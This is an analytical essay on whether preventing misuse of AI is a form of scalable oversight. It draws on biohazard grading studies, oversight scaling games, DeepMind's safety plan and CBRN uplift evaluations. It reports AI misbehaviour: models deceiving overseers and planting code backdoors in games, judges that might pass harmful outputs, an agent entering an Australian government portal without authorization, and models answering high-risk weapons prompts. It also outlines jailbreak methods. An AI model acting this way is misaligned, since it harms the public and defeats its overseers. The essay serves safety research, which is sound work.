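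A prediction like this is harder to grade than a troubleshooting answer. An expert might find it plausible but have to run the experiment to learn whether it is correct. Running the experiment is fine for a gene therapy, but a developer can't make a more dangerous virus just to check whether a model's advice works. If a grader has to know whether an answer is correct, the premise that people cannot supply the labels looks strong here.

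### Recognizing danger without solving the problem

A grader can often decide whether an answer would help someone do something dangerous without knowing whether the answer is correct, because the topic, purpose and target are plain. Someone taking the virology test, by contrast, has to find the exact fault in an experiment. Even a reader who could never have written advice on making a human virus spread more easily would find it alarming.

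SecureBio's work depends on this kind of recognition. Its staff left a small amount of virology out of the test because they judged it too hazardous. They also built BioTIER, the set of biology prompts for testing safeguards, from 542 prompts that experts had curated and sorted by whether a model should answer or refuse them. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refused more than 90%. Experts had already identified the high-risk prompts as dangerous, so the problem was getting the model to act on their judgment.

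Some evidence also suggests that experts can recognize danger in the answers of a model that outscores them. Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning two early versions of GPT-5.5. They noticed that the safer alternatives it offered occasionally still contained dual-use information. SecureBio's automated tests showed a similar problem in one protein-design task, where the model stated a refusal in every run but often went on to describe an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A grader who only checked for a refusal would have missed this, but the biologists could read the content.

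However, 22 hours of conversation can reveal only the problems that experts notice. The experts may also have been unusually well placed to judge. For example, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study researchers had already carried out but not published. A grader assessing a truly new idea would have no such study for comparison.

Judging an answer by its appearance can fail in two ways. First, an answer may look dangerous but be wrong, such as a detailed procedure with one quantity far off. If the grader marks it as harmful, the model learns to refuse something that would not have worked, which does little harm to safety. The error matters more in a test of the model's capabilities, where it would make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

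An answer may also look routine but supply the step that someone was missing, and a grader's mistake is much more serious in this case. All the techniques in the Virology Capabilities Test are standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, but SecureBio notes that the models' troubleshooting skills apply equally well to the most worrying techniques. An explanation of why a cell culture failed may contain nothing alarming, and even the best virologist can't tell from the text whether it would help an attacker, because that depends on what the attacker is trying to do and where they are stuck. Part of the problem is that the grader lacks information about the user, which greater expertise or a better AI grader wouldn't supply.

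Expertise matters most when the method is new. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that even top players can't reliably recognize as good. A model that far ahead of experts in virology might propose a harmless-looking step whose importance no expert could see. The grader would then be no more likely to flag that step than an ordinary answer, and increasing the penalty for harmful answers would not fix this.

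### How well people and models grade hazardous science

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how harmful an answer looks from how much it would help someone cause harm. They compiled 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, plus 600 legitimate ones that use the same alarming vocabulary. They scored answers on "executability" (whether they were complete and accurate enough to carry out) and "net-new risk" (how much they added to what is publicly available). The second measure is close to uplift and includes the work of assembling scattered facts into a usable whole.

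Three PhD candidates with relevant expertise independently graded a sample of 173 cases. When they gave a single score for harmfulness, their agreement was only 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they scored executability and net-new risk separately, agreement rose to 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk. Li and colleagues concluded that the graders had enough expertise but weighed the two aspects differently. How a developer asks the question therefore greatly affects the quality of human labels, although graders who agree can still miss the same things.

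Labeling also took about an hour and a half per case. At that rate, labeling 182,831 examples, the number of AI comparisons for harmlessness in Constitutional AI, would take around 270,000 hours, or more than 130 years of full-time work for one person. A developer would need far fewer labels for biology alone, but the time required is already a serious obstacle in a field where experts can still provide them.

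Models grade answers faster, but surface features can mislead them. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to alter answers to 200 harmful questions. In some versions, it changed critical values so that the procedure would no longer work. Models that read an answer and gave it one overall score rated these versions about the same as the originals. In other versions, it added safety warnings but left the harmful content unchanged, which cut the average score from StrongReject, an existing grading method, by 54%.

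Li and colleagues' own method gives the grading model more help. It first searches the web and specialist databases, writes a ten-item checklist of what a workable answer needs, and compares the answer with the list. Separately, it searches for up to ten of the answer's technical claims to see how easily a person could find each one. With this method, scores for the sabotaged procedures fell by 27%, while the added warnings made little difference.

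The checklist mattered more than the choice of model, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. With the checklist, the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached an agreement of 0.74 with the experts on executability, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly, reached only 0.55. (This is a different measure of agreement, but 1 is again perfect.)

The method is weaker on hazards that people don't yet understand, which is where the claim about superhuman AI most needs it. It writes the checklist from existing sources before it looks at the answer, so a new route to the same result might fail because it omits a step that everyone thought was essential. A second model reviews the verdict and can overrule it, but it may not recognize the new route either. Models also set the severity level of each question by majority vote, and human experts decided only when the models tied or refused. The agreement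 with experts is good evidence that the method works on hazards that people understand, but little evidence that it works on others.

### Sandwiching, and a version for hazards

A sandwiching experiment can test whether AI help makes up for missing expertise. Cotra proposed choosing a model that is better at a task than one group of people but worse than a group of experts, then trying to help the less capable group reproduce the experts' judgments. For example, people who can't program might train a coding model with the help of other models that explain technical terms. The experts would take part only in the final check.

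Bowman and colleagues tried a simple form of this with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. One group of participants answered specialized exam questions. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Both groups could question the chatbot however they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
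| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Group vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat its best solo score by about ten percentage points on both tasks. They cross-examined it, for instance by asking about each possible answer in a fresh conversation and looking for inconsistencies. But the participants learned the correct answer after each question, which supervisors of a superhuman model would not. They were also sometimes too trusting. On the exam questions where the group voted most confidently, its answer was right only 81% of the time.

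Both tasks had clear right answers and neither involved judging harm, but the same design would work for judgments of harm. Researchers could collect answers to biology questions, ranging from harmless to seriously worrying, under secure conditions. The answers would include procedures with hidden errors, like those in SciHazard, and routine-looking advice that supplies a crucial step. A panel of virologists would provide the reference labels, because the Virology Capabilities Test suggests that one virologist is not enough. The panelists would grade independently before conferring, and would score executability and net-new risk separately.

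People with no training in biology would then grade the same answers with AI help, without seeing the panel's labels. For comparison, other non-experts and individual virologists would grade without help, and the AI would grade alone. The researchers would record how many harmful answers each group caught and how many harmless ones it flagged by mistake.

If virologists working alone matched the panel, recognizing dangerous answers would be easier than the test scores suggest, and the premise that people can't supply the labels would be false for present-day virology. If they missed many dangerous answers that non-experts with AI help caught, that would be good evidence that misuse prevention in this field both needs scalable oversight and can benefit from it. If only the panel did well, a developer would have reliable judges but too few of them. The researchers could also secretly tell the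 AI helper to conceal some hazards, to see how much the results depend on its honesty.

Such an experiment only works while a panel can supply the right answers. Cotra thought that methods that had worked across many subjects and levels of expertise would have a good chance of still working once models became slightly better than the best humans. A more pessimistic commenter on the post compared the situation to a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer to write a contract. People have had this problem for centuries, and the owner can still end up with a contract that looks good but isn't. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. In hazard grading, the corresponding failure would be an unsafe answer that the graders and their AI helper all considered safe.

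### What happens as the gap widens

The wider the gap between supervisor and model, the less likely supervision is to work, at least when the model is trying to defeat it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. They rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

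p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H is the opponent's score in that game and G is the overseer's. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about one game in eleven.

Skill in a particular game doesn't always increase at the same rate as general ability, so Engels and colleagues also fitted lines relating the two. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability, with intermediate models supervising one another where that helped.

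| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

The success rates generally fall further as the gap grows. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All four figures come from fitted lines and simplified games, so they are better evidence of the trend's direction than of exact failure rates.

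None of these games involved grading how harmful an answer is. The opponent was always hostile to the overseer, as a misaligned model would be, so the estimates may be too pessimistic for refusal training with an honest model. Li and colleagues studied the grading of harm and compared stronger and weaker graders, but they did not measure how accuracy changes as the model that writes the answers becomes more capable relative to its grader.

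Backdoor Code comes closest to separating the ability to produce a hazard from the ability to recognize one. More capable models succeeded more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable models. If dangerous biology followed the same pattern, models could become much better at producing hazards without making them harder to spot. But the backdoors in the game were often obvious to people, whereas a harmful step in a laboratory procedure may look exactly like a harmless one.

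## Google DeepMind's plan, which treats hostile users and hostile models separately

The models in those oversight games were trying to defeat their overseers, but in a typical case of misuse the hostile party is a person. Google DeepMind organized its plan for the safety of advanced AI around this difference, proposing scalable oversight (which it calls "amplified oversight") for hostile models and separate defenses for hostile users. This separation suggests an objection to the claim that preventing misuse is a special case of scalable oversight. A developer can ask its strongest model what is dangerous when the user is hostile, but it can't rely on that model's judgment when the model itself is hostile.

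### Risks sorted by intent

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues planned for AI systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They considered only severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, and described four ways it could happen.

| Risk area | Who has bad intent | Example |
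|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system | A coding model plants a flaw that later lets it release code without oversight |
| Mistakes | Nobody | An AI system running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Nobody | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions until humanity loses control |

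These areas can overlap. For example, if a misaligned model recruited a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the developer would need defenses from both. Shah and colleagues left mistakes and structural risks out of the plan. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe mistakes unlikely, and thought structural risks often need new norms or institutions.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system "knew", a word they use very broadly. They count a model as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the model or its training, even if the model can't put it into words. A model that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. A model that designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties would generally have made a mistake too,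 and they say their approach to oversight would not catch this.

### Defenses against hostile users

The plan for misuse is to keep dangerous abilities from people who would abuse them. It starts with threat modeling, in which specialists work out who might attack, how, and which AI abilities would substantially help them. The developer then tests whether the model has those abilities, and adds safeguards unless the results support an argument that it doesn't.

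Refusal training is one of these safeguards, but Shah and colleagues don't expect it to be enough. They cite evidence that most of its effect comes from the first few words of the answer, and they describe jailbreaks that use role play or hide the harmful question in a math problem. Developers can search for such attacks and train the model to resist them. But the similar problem of protecting image classifiers from inputs designed to fool them has remained largely unsolved for a decade, despite more than 9,000 papers.

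A more thorough safeguard would be to remove the dangerous ability. A developer could filter hazardous material out of the training data, but would first have to classify all of it as harmful or harmless, which Shah and colleagues expect to be expensive and somewhat inaccurate. A developer could also try to make a trained model forget what it learned, though researchers dispute whether existing methods erase the knowledge or only suppress it.

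Other safeguards apply while people use the model. A monitoring system can examine the current request and answer, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. It may combine simple detectors that read the model's internal activity with separate classifiers, general language models and human reviewers. To save money, a small model can check everything and pass uncertain cases to a larger one. If the system detects misuse, the developer can end the conversation, tell the model to refuse or switch the user to a weaker model. The developer can also reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted users.

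Shah and colleagues add two kinds of defense that work outside the conversation. The first protects the model's weights by limiting which staff can reach them, hardening the computers that hold them and keeping them encrypted even while the model runs. The second uses AI to make society more resilient, for instance by patching critical infrastructure or detecting pandemics earlier. A "red team" also attacks the safeguards to find their weaknesses. The team might get full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

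Several of these measures, including refusal labels, data filters and monitoring systems, depend on judgments of harm. Encrypting the weights or patching a power company's software doesn't require such judgments.

### Defenses against hostile models

Against misalignment, the first line of defense is to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful aims, using feedback from amplified oversight. This feedback is meant to be as good as a person could give if they understood all of a superhuman model's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second model could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could assess quickly.

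Debate goes further by letting each model also challenge the other's criticisms. The theoretical case for it comes from computer science. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one. If two debaters play perfectly, a judge with the same limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists think is a much larger class. This works because the judge only has to check the one path the debaters take through an exponentially large tree of possible arguments.

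Debate works in practice only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one. A dishonest debater can break an argument into many steps, one of which is false. If neither side knows which one, the honest debater can only guess. Experiments had also given mixed results by 2025. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. Grading a dangerous answer is probably closer to this setting than to one with hidden information, because the judge can read the whole answer and lacks only the expertise to assess it.

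Good feedback on individual answers doesn't guarantee good behavior in unusual situations, so Shah and colleagues propose "robust training", in which the developer searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains on those too. Since amplified oversight is expensive, cheaper AI judges do most of the grading. As a second line of defense in case these measures fail, the developer limits what the model can access and monitors what it does, as it would with an employee who may be disloyal.

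### No stated link between the two

The misuse chapter never mentions amplified oversight, and Shah and colleagues don't seem to say anywhere else that safeguards against misuse need it. In a general passage, they plan to rely on amplified oversight for AI systems whose concepts or abilities unaided humans can't easily understand, but they don't connect this with refusals. They expect their approach to misuse to keep working for future dangerous abilities, provided that threat modeling identifies the risks before they cause severe harm. This condition is hard to meet for a superhuman model, because somebody has to foresee what it could do.

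The difference is clearest in the two monitoring systems. Both start with a check that takes little compute and escalate doubtful cases. In the misuse chapter those cases go to a larger model, while in the plan for misalignment they can go as far as amplified oversight. A larger model is adequate as the final check only if the developer trusts it, and the misuse chapter seems to assume that the developer does.

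The plan doesn't completely separate misuse from misalignment. In the chapter on misalignment, Shah and colleagues list Constitutional AI as a method of amplified oversight, even though Anthropic had used it to train models to refuse harmful requests. The same chapter discusses how to enforce a detailed refusal policy. Since the plan includes a method that works on both problems, a defender of the claim could argue that Shah and colleagues overlooked the link between them.

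The timing may also explain why the link is missing. In their 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues cited early evidence that existing models did not meaningfully help bad actors cause severe harm. It was not yet urgent to work out who would label answers that no expert understood. Their silence on the link is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and the structural objection has to be judged on its own merits.

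### The strongest model as judge

Suppose a model writes an answer about virology that no human expert can assess. The developer can show it to a second copy of the model and ask whether the answer would help someone cause serious harm. The second copy has the same knowledge and ability as the first. The hostile party is the user, who probably knows much less about virology than either copy, since someone who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask.

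If the model is hostile, a second copy is not much help on its own, because it may share the first copy's aims and so approve harmful answers. The developer could use a weaker model that it trusts more as the judge, but the weaker model may miss what the stronger one hides. The developer could also set up a debate, but would then need good reason to think that honest debaters win. Neither problem arises if the model is honest.

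A defender of the claim could point out that asking a model is scalable oversight under the 2022 definition, because the model supplies a judgment that people can't make unaided. But preventing misuse would then be an easy case, which a developer could handle without debate or any other method for supervising a model that might be lying.

The objection holds only if the model knows the answer is dangerous, it reports this honestly, and the user can't fool it.

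A model may be able to produce something dangerous without recognizing the danger, as with the compound that has unforeseen destructive properties. If a user secretly wanted a weapon, the model would have helped without knowing it, and a second copy would probably miss the danger too. The judge would then be no more likely to flag this answer than a harmless one (q no higher than f), and refusal training fails under that condition.

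But amplified oversight wouldn't solve this problem either, because it brings out what the model knows, and here the model doesn't know about the danger. For such mistakes, Shah and colleagues suggest using more capable AI, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect and releasing it in stages. The model's ignorance therefore weakens the objection, because even the strongest judge may not be good enough. But it doesn't support the claim, since better oversight wouldn't fix it.

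The claim is more plausible if the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. A judge that reads an answer once might know two facts about a virus but not notice that together they make the answer dangerous, while a critic that searches for such combinations might notice. McAleese and colleagues (2024), whom Shah and colleagues cite, trained models to look for bugs in code, and human raters caught more bugs with these models than without them. If critics also helped find hazards, amplified oversight would improve refusal training even when every copy of the model was honest.

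The assumption of honesty is harder to defend without bringing in alignment. Shah and colleagues worry that a misaligned judge might deliberately let another model's bad outputs pass. A judge can also be unreliable without intending to be. They describe a stock-trading AI that is rewarded for making money but penalized if it is caught trading on inside information. It may come to "honestly believe" that its fraud was legitimate. Similarly, a judge whose developer penalizes needless refusals might learn to regard borderline answers as safe. Its verdicts would then be sincere but wrong, which would still count as misalignment under their broad definition of knowledge.

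A developer can test a judge on answers that the developer already knows to be harmful. Shah and colleagues think such tests are especially useful, because a judge can protect a type of bad behavior only by ignoring it almost every time. Flagging even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behavior away. But for a hazard that no person understands, the developer has to assume that the judge is as honest as it was about familiar hazards.

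A developer could also use a judge from the previous generation of models, which it has already aligned. This judge may be more trustworthy, but it is less capable than the model it judges. For superhuman hazards, the developer may have to choose between a judge that knows enough and a judge it has good reason to trust. Misuse prevention then depends on alignment, although alignment alone would not protect the weights from theft.

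The third assumption, that the user can't fool the judge, matters less during training, when the developer chooses the prompts. Once the public can use the model, a trick that works on the model may also work on a judge with the same weights. Shah and colleagues note that researchers have found jailbreaks that work across many language models, and that human reviewers, though much slower, may be harder to exploit. If a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, the judge may need to see the user's other conversations.

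The strongest judge may also take too much computing power to run on every message. A developer who uses a smaller judge for that reason brings back the difference in ability. This is a scalable oversight problem in the 2016 sense, and more computing power would solve it.

### Agents that carry out a user's wishes

Ngo argues that the distinction between hostile users and hostile models becomes less useful once AI systems act on their own. A person can misuse an agent by giving it a harmful goal and leaving it to work, and the result may look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal itself. Ngo also compares detecting a model that changes its behavior when it gets the chance to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted in a model. In both cases, certain inputs cause a sudden and radical change in behavior.

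Ngo would rather talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge of such a group, and he argues that most of the time they don't need to. The talk was a deliberate provocation, but the point about agents is a good one, because a system can stop an agent from attacking a power grid without identifying who wanted the attack.

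Grace (2020) raised a different difficulty in *Misalignment and misuse*. A disaster may need bad choices by both the user and the AI system. In her example, a businessman named Bob buys an AI system to plan his company's strategy because it will save his business, even though he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. The systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to keep businesses like his thriving. Bob knowingly accepted this outcome, and the AI systems had values that nobody else would want fulfilled. Shah and colleagues allow their areas to overlap, so they can accommodate such a case, but sorting by intent doesn't help much in deciding how to prevent it.

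For refusal training, however, the important step is the first one, which Ngo sets aside. An honest model can recognize and refuse a harmful request from a person, but if the harmful goal comes from the agent itself, there may be no such request to refuse, and it is unwise to ask the agent to judge its own plan. The developer therefore needs to know whether the model belongs to the coalition before relying on it for labels.

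### An intrusion that no user asked for

An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how harm can occur without a harmful request. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Officials said the agent had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the task as research into the cost of public healthcare in Australia.

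No outside customer seems to have been involved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had accessed Australian government sites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation", and apologized. None of these accounts suggests that anyone asked the agent to break into anything.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), the intrusion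 occurred on June 18 and OpenAI notified the government agency responsible for the portal on September 10.

Since no user intended harm, this was not misuse in DeepMind's sense. Whether it was misalignment or a mistake depends on why the agent entered those areas. Shah and colleagues would probably call the intrusion misalignment if training had rewarded the agent for finding information by any available route. If the agent had no way of telling that the areas were off limits, it would be a mistake. The site did offer anonymous public downloads, so the boundary may have been unclear, but the published facts are not enough to decide between the two.

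A grader of requests would have been right to approve this one, because researching healthcare costs is harmless. The grader needed to judge a particular action instead, and a competent security engineer could probably have done so without superhuman knowledge. The case partly supports Ngo, since a criminal who told an agent to enter the same site might have caused an almost identical intrusion, and the same monitoring could have stopped both. But refusal training could have prevented only the intrusion that the criminal requested.

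### Weak actors and powerful ones

"Misuse" also covers people in very different positions. Some are currently weak, such as members of a terrorist group, and AI might give them abilities they could never have acquired alone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried seriously to produce biological weapons and failed. This danger is greatest where attack is easier than defense, because otherwise AI would help defenders just as much. Refusals are well suited to this case because they can deny weak actors the knowledge they lack.

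Other people are already powerful, and AI could let them dominate everyone else. A head of government might use it to stage a coup or run a surveillance state, and the chief executive of an AI company might use the company's models to take power. Such people may be authorized to use the model, so protecting its weights from thieves doesn't help. More promising measures include transparency about what AI companies are doing, which makes a small conspiracy harder, and strict controls on what insiders can do with the models.

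Refusals might still hinder a powerful insider. If a company's standard model refused to help an executive with a coup, the executive would need a version without refusal training, and the company could require several people to approve access to it. But a government that wants to watch dissidents more closely may make requests that look like ordinary data analysis, and it may also be able to order the developer to comply.

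Shah and colleagues mention that AI could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it and make a bad actor less dependent on help from other people. But they define misuse as harm against the developer's intent, which doesn't clearly cover the developer's own leaders using its model to seize power. The labeling argument has the same limit, because it assumes a well-meaning developer who wants correct labels.

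Ngo points out that the best policy can reverse depending on who the attacker is. Releasing a model's weights publicly may help terrorists build biological weapons. But states have built most of the worst such weapons, and they will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it. If states are the main threat, releasing the weights could be worthwhile because it helps everyone else defend themselves.

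The worry that better alignment can make misuse worse applies especially to misuse by powerful people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compared technical approaches to alignment and concluded that many current ones, and their likely improvements, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In DeepMind's plan, for example, Shah and colleagues describe part of their work as developing ways to align models to "arbitrary training targets", which they hope will help governments regulate AI, but the same methods could align a model with a dictator's wishes.

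To reduce this risk, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models more robust and limiting the damage they can do, but they particularly emphasize good governance. That emphasis fits misuse by the powerful, because people seldom lack the expertise to judge such requests. Most people could recognize a plan to overthrow an elected government, but it is harder to make sure that somebody has the authority to refuse.

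## Capability thresholds and the argument that a model cannot help

Refusals, vetting and monitoring are useful only if the model could otherwise give dangerous help. The simplest way to avoid the labeling problem is therefore to show through tests that the model can't give serious help (the inability argument). Anthropic stopped relying on this argument for its most capable models in May 2025, and a year later the company reported that a new model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

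### The steps of the argument

The developer begins with a threat model, which identifies the obstacles an AI system could remove for an attacker. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known weapon. Nobody can test this ability directly without making the weapon, so evaluators use proxy tests. They might ask the model exam questions about pathogens, plant an error in a laboratory procedure for it to find, or have volunteers plan an imaginary attack.

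A low score means little unless the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. They have to get past the model's refusals, give it the tools an attacker would have and try many ways of prompting it, a process known as elicitation. They also need a safety margin, because they may miss some of the model's ability and because users may later find better ways to draw on it. In simplified form, the developer has to show that

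m + e + g < T

Here m is the ability the tests measured, e is the ability the evaluators failed to draw out, g is what better tools and prompts could add before the next round of tests, and T is the level at which the model would start to give serious help. If the inequality holds, nobody needs to judge requests in that field. But the tests provide only m, and people have to estimate e, g and T.

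Estimates of T often assume that attackers need tacit knowledge, meaning practical laboratory skill, that a chatbot can't teach. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* and warn that assessments based on this assumption and on inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemical syntheses needed for an explosive. If they are right, T is lower than many developers have assumed.

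### Amazon's case for releasing Nova Premier

Amazon published an assessment of this kind in July 2025 for Nova Premier, its most capable model at the time. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it only if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that provides "material uplift beyond what is available through public tools or research" and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. A model can therefore give expert-level answers and still be below the threshold.

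On the automated tests, Nova Premier improved modestly on the earlier Nova Pro in knowledge and by more in laboratory procedure. It scored 84% in biology and 66% in chemistry on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, two and three percentage points more than Nova Pro. Scores rose from 34% to 48% on questions that ask for the correction to a faulty laboratory protocol, and from 10% to 23% on a harder set with open-ended answers, which a model graded. Krishna and colleagues did not say what score on any of these tests would cross the threshold. A later Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), adds that Nova Premier scored 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the virologists' average.

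An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then gave the model 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold.

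Krishna and colleagues list this exercise under uplift studies, but they describe no comparison group working without the model. The exercise therefore measured how good the answers were, not how much more they helped than a search engine would. The model also refused about a third of the prompts, so the evaluators did not learn what it could have said in response to those.

The hacking tests also fail to separate what the model can't do from what its safeguards stop it from doing. In one challenge, Amazon's content filters stopped the model before it could produce a working attack. In others, the model described the right approach but left out the final steps, which the paper attributes to safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If that explanation is right, the low scores do not show that the model is unable to carry out attacks. Amazon judged Nova Premier safe to release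 with its refusals and filters in place, so its argument rested partly on those safeguards as well as on the model's inability to help. Relying on safeguards still requires someone to decide what the model should refuse.

### A control group for imaginary attacks

Amazon and Nemesys made a much more careful attempt to measure uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026). They defined in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the study covers and how large an improvement matters. They recruited 527 participants, most of whom had taken a college course in a relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. Each participant received a fictional attacker's profile and planned an attack in one of four fields. The aim was to cause at least 100 casualties in three of the fields,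 and to smuggle material across a border in the nuclear scenario.

One group planned with only a search engine. A second had the model from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers measure two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the advantage of having the model from the start over planning without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement from reworking an existing plan with the model's help.

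Experts in the science and in terrorist operations scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one score improved in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount that was at least a tenth of the scale. Experts also rated whether the model taught as well as an experienced teacher with a PhD, and estimated the chance that a plan made with the model would succeed in delivering the weapon.

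| Field | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Answers were expert-level in every field, but material uplift appeared only in the radiological one. Experts were equally impressed by the instruction in chemistry and radiology, but only the radiology plans improved enough to count as material uplift. A grader who read only the model-assisted plans would probably have thought the two fields about equally worrying. This is good evidence that even experts can't determine uplift from the text alone.

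The decision rule is better at preventing false alarms than at showing that a model is safe, because a small study can easily fail to find a significant difference. According to Gupta and colleagues, an early study by the research institute RAND compared 15 teams and found no significant effect, but with so few teams it could have detected only a very large one. Suppose a study estimates an uplift of 8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 6. The result is not significant, and it is below the 10-point bar. But the 95% confidence interval extends up to 8 + 1.96 × 6, or about 20 points, twice the bar. For an inability argument, the developer should have to show that the top of this interval is below the bar.

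Requiring uplift in both comparisons makes it even easier to find "no material uplift". In at least one field, the two kinds of uplift changed significantly in opposite directions. An attacker who starts from nothing needs only the first kind.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model on adversarial examples and updating its content filters. In repeat tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The safeguards worked on the people who took part, but this is no longer an argument that the model cannot help, because the earlier tests had shown that it could. The Nova 2.0 Lite report describes what may be the same study, with nearly 800 participants, radiological uplift and extra filters added in response. Amazon still placed that model below its overall threshold.

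### When tests could no longer rule the risk out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, effective May 14, 2025, commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That month, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* cites the decision as an early case of safeguards preceding a clear verdict.

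This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. It also shows that an inability argument can fail once the tests are too weak to prove a model safe, even if no one has proved it dangerous.

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model cannot help, its safeguards have to work everywhere the model is used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where roughly 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse. The missing filters would hardly have mattered if the models had been plainly unable to help.

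By June 2026 there was stronger evidence of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of a model that share the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic assessed the underlying model against two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

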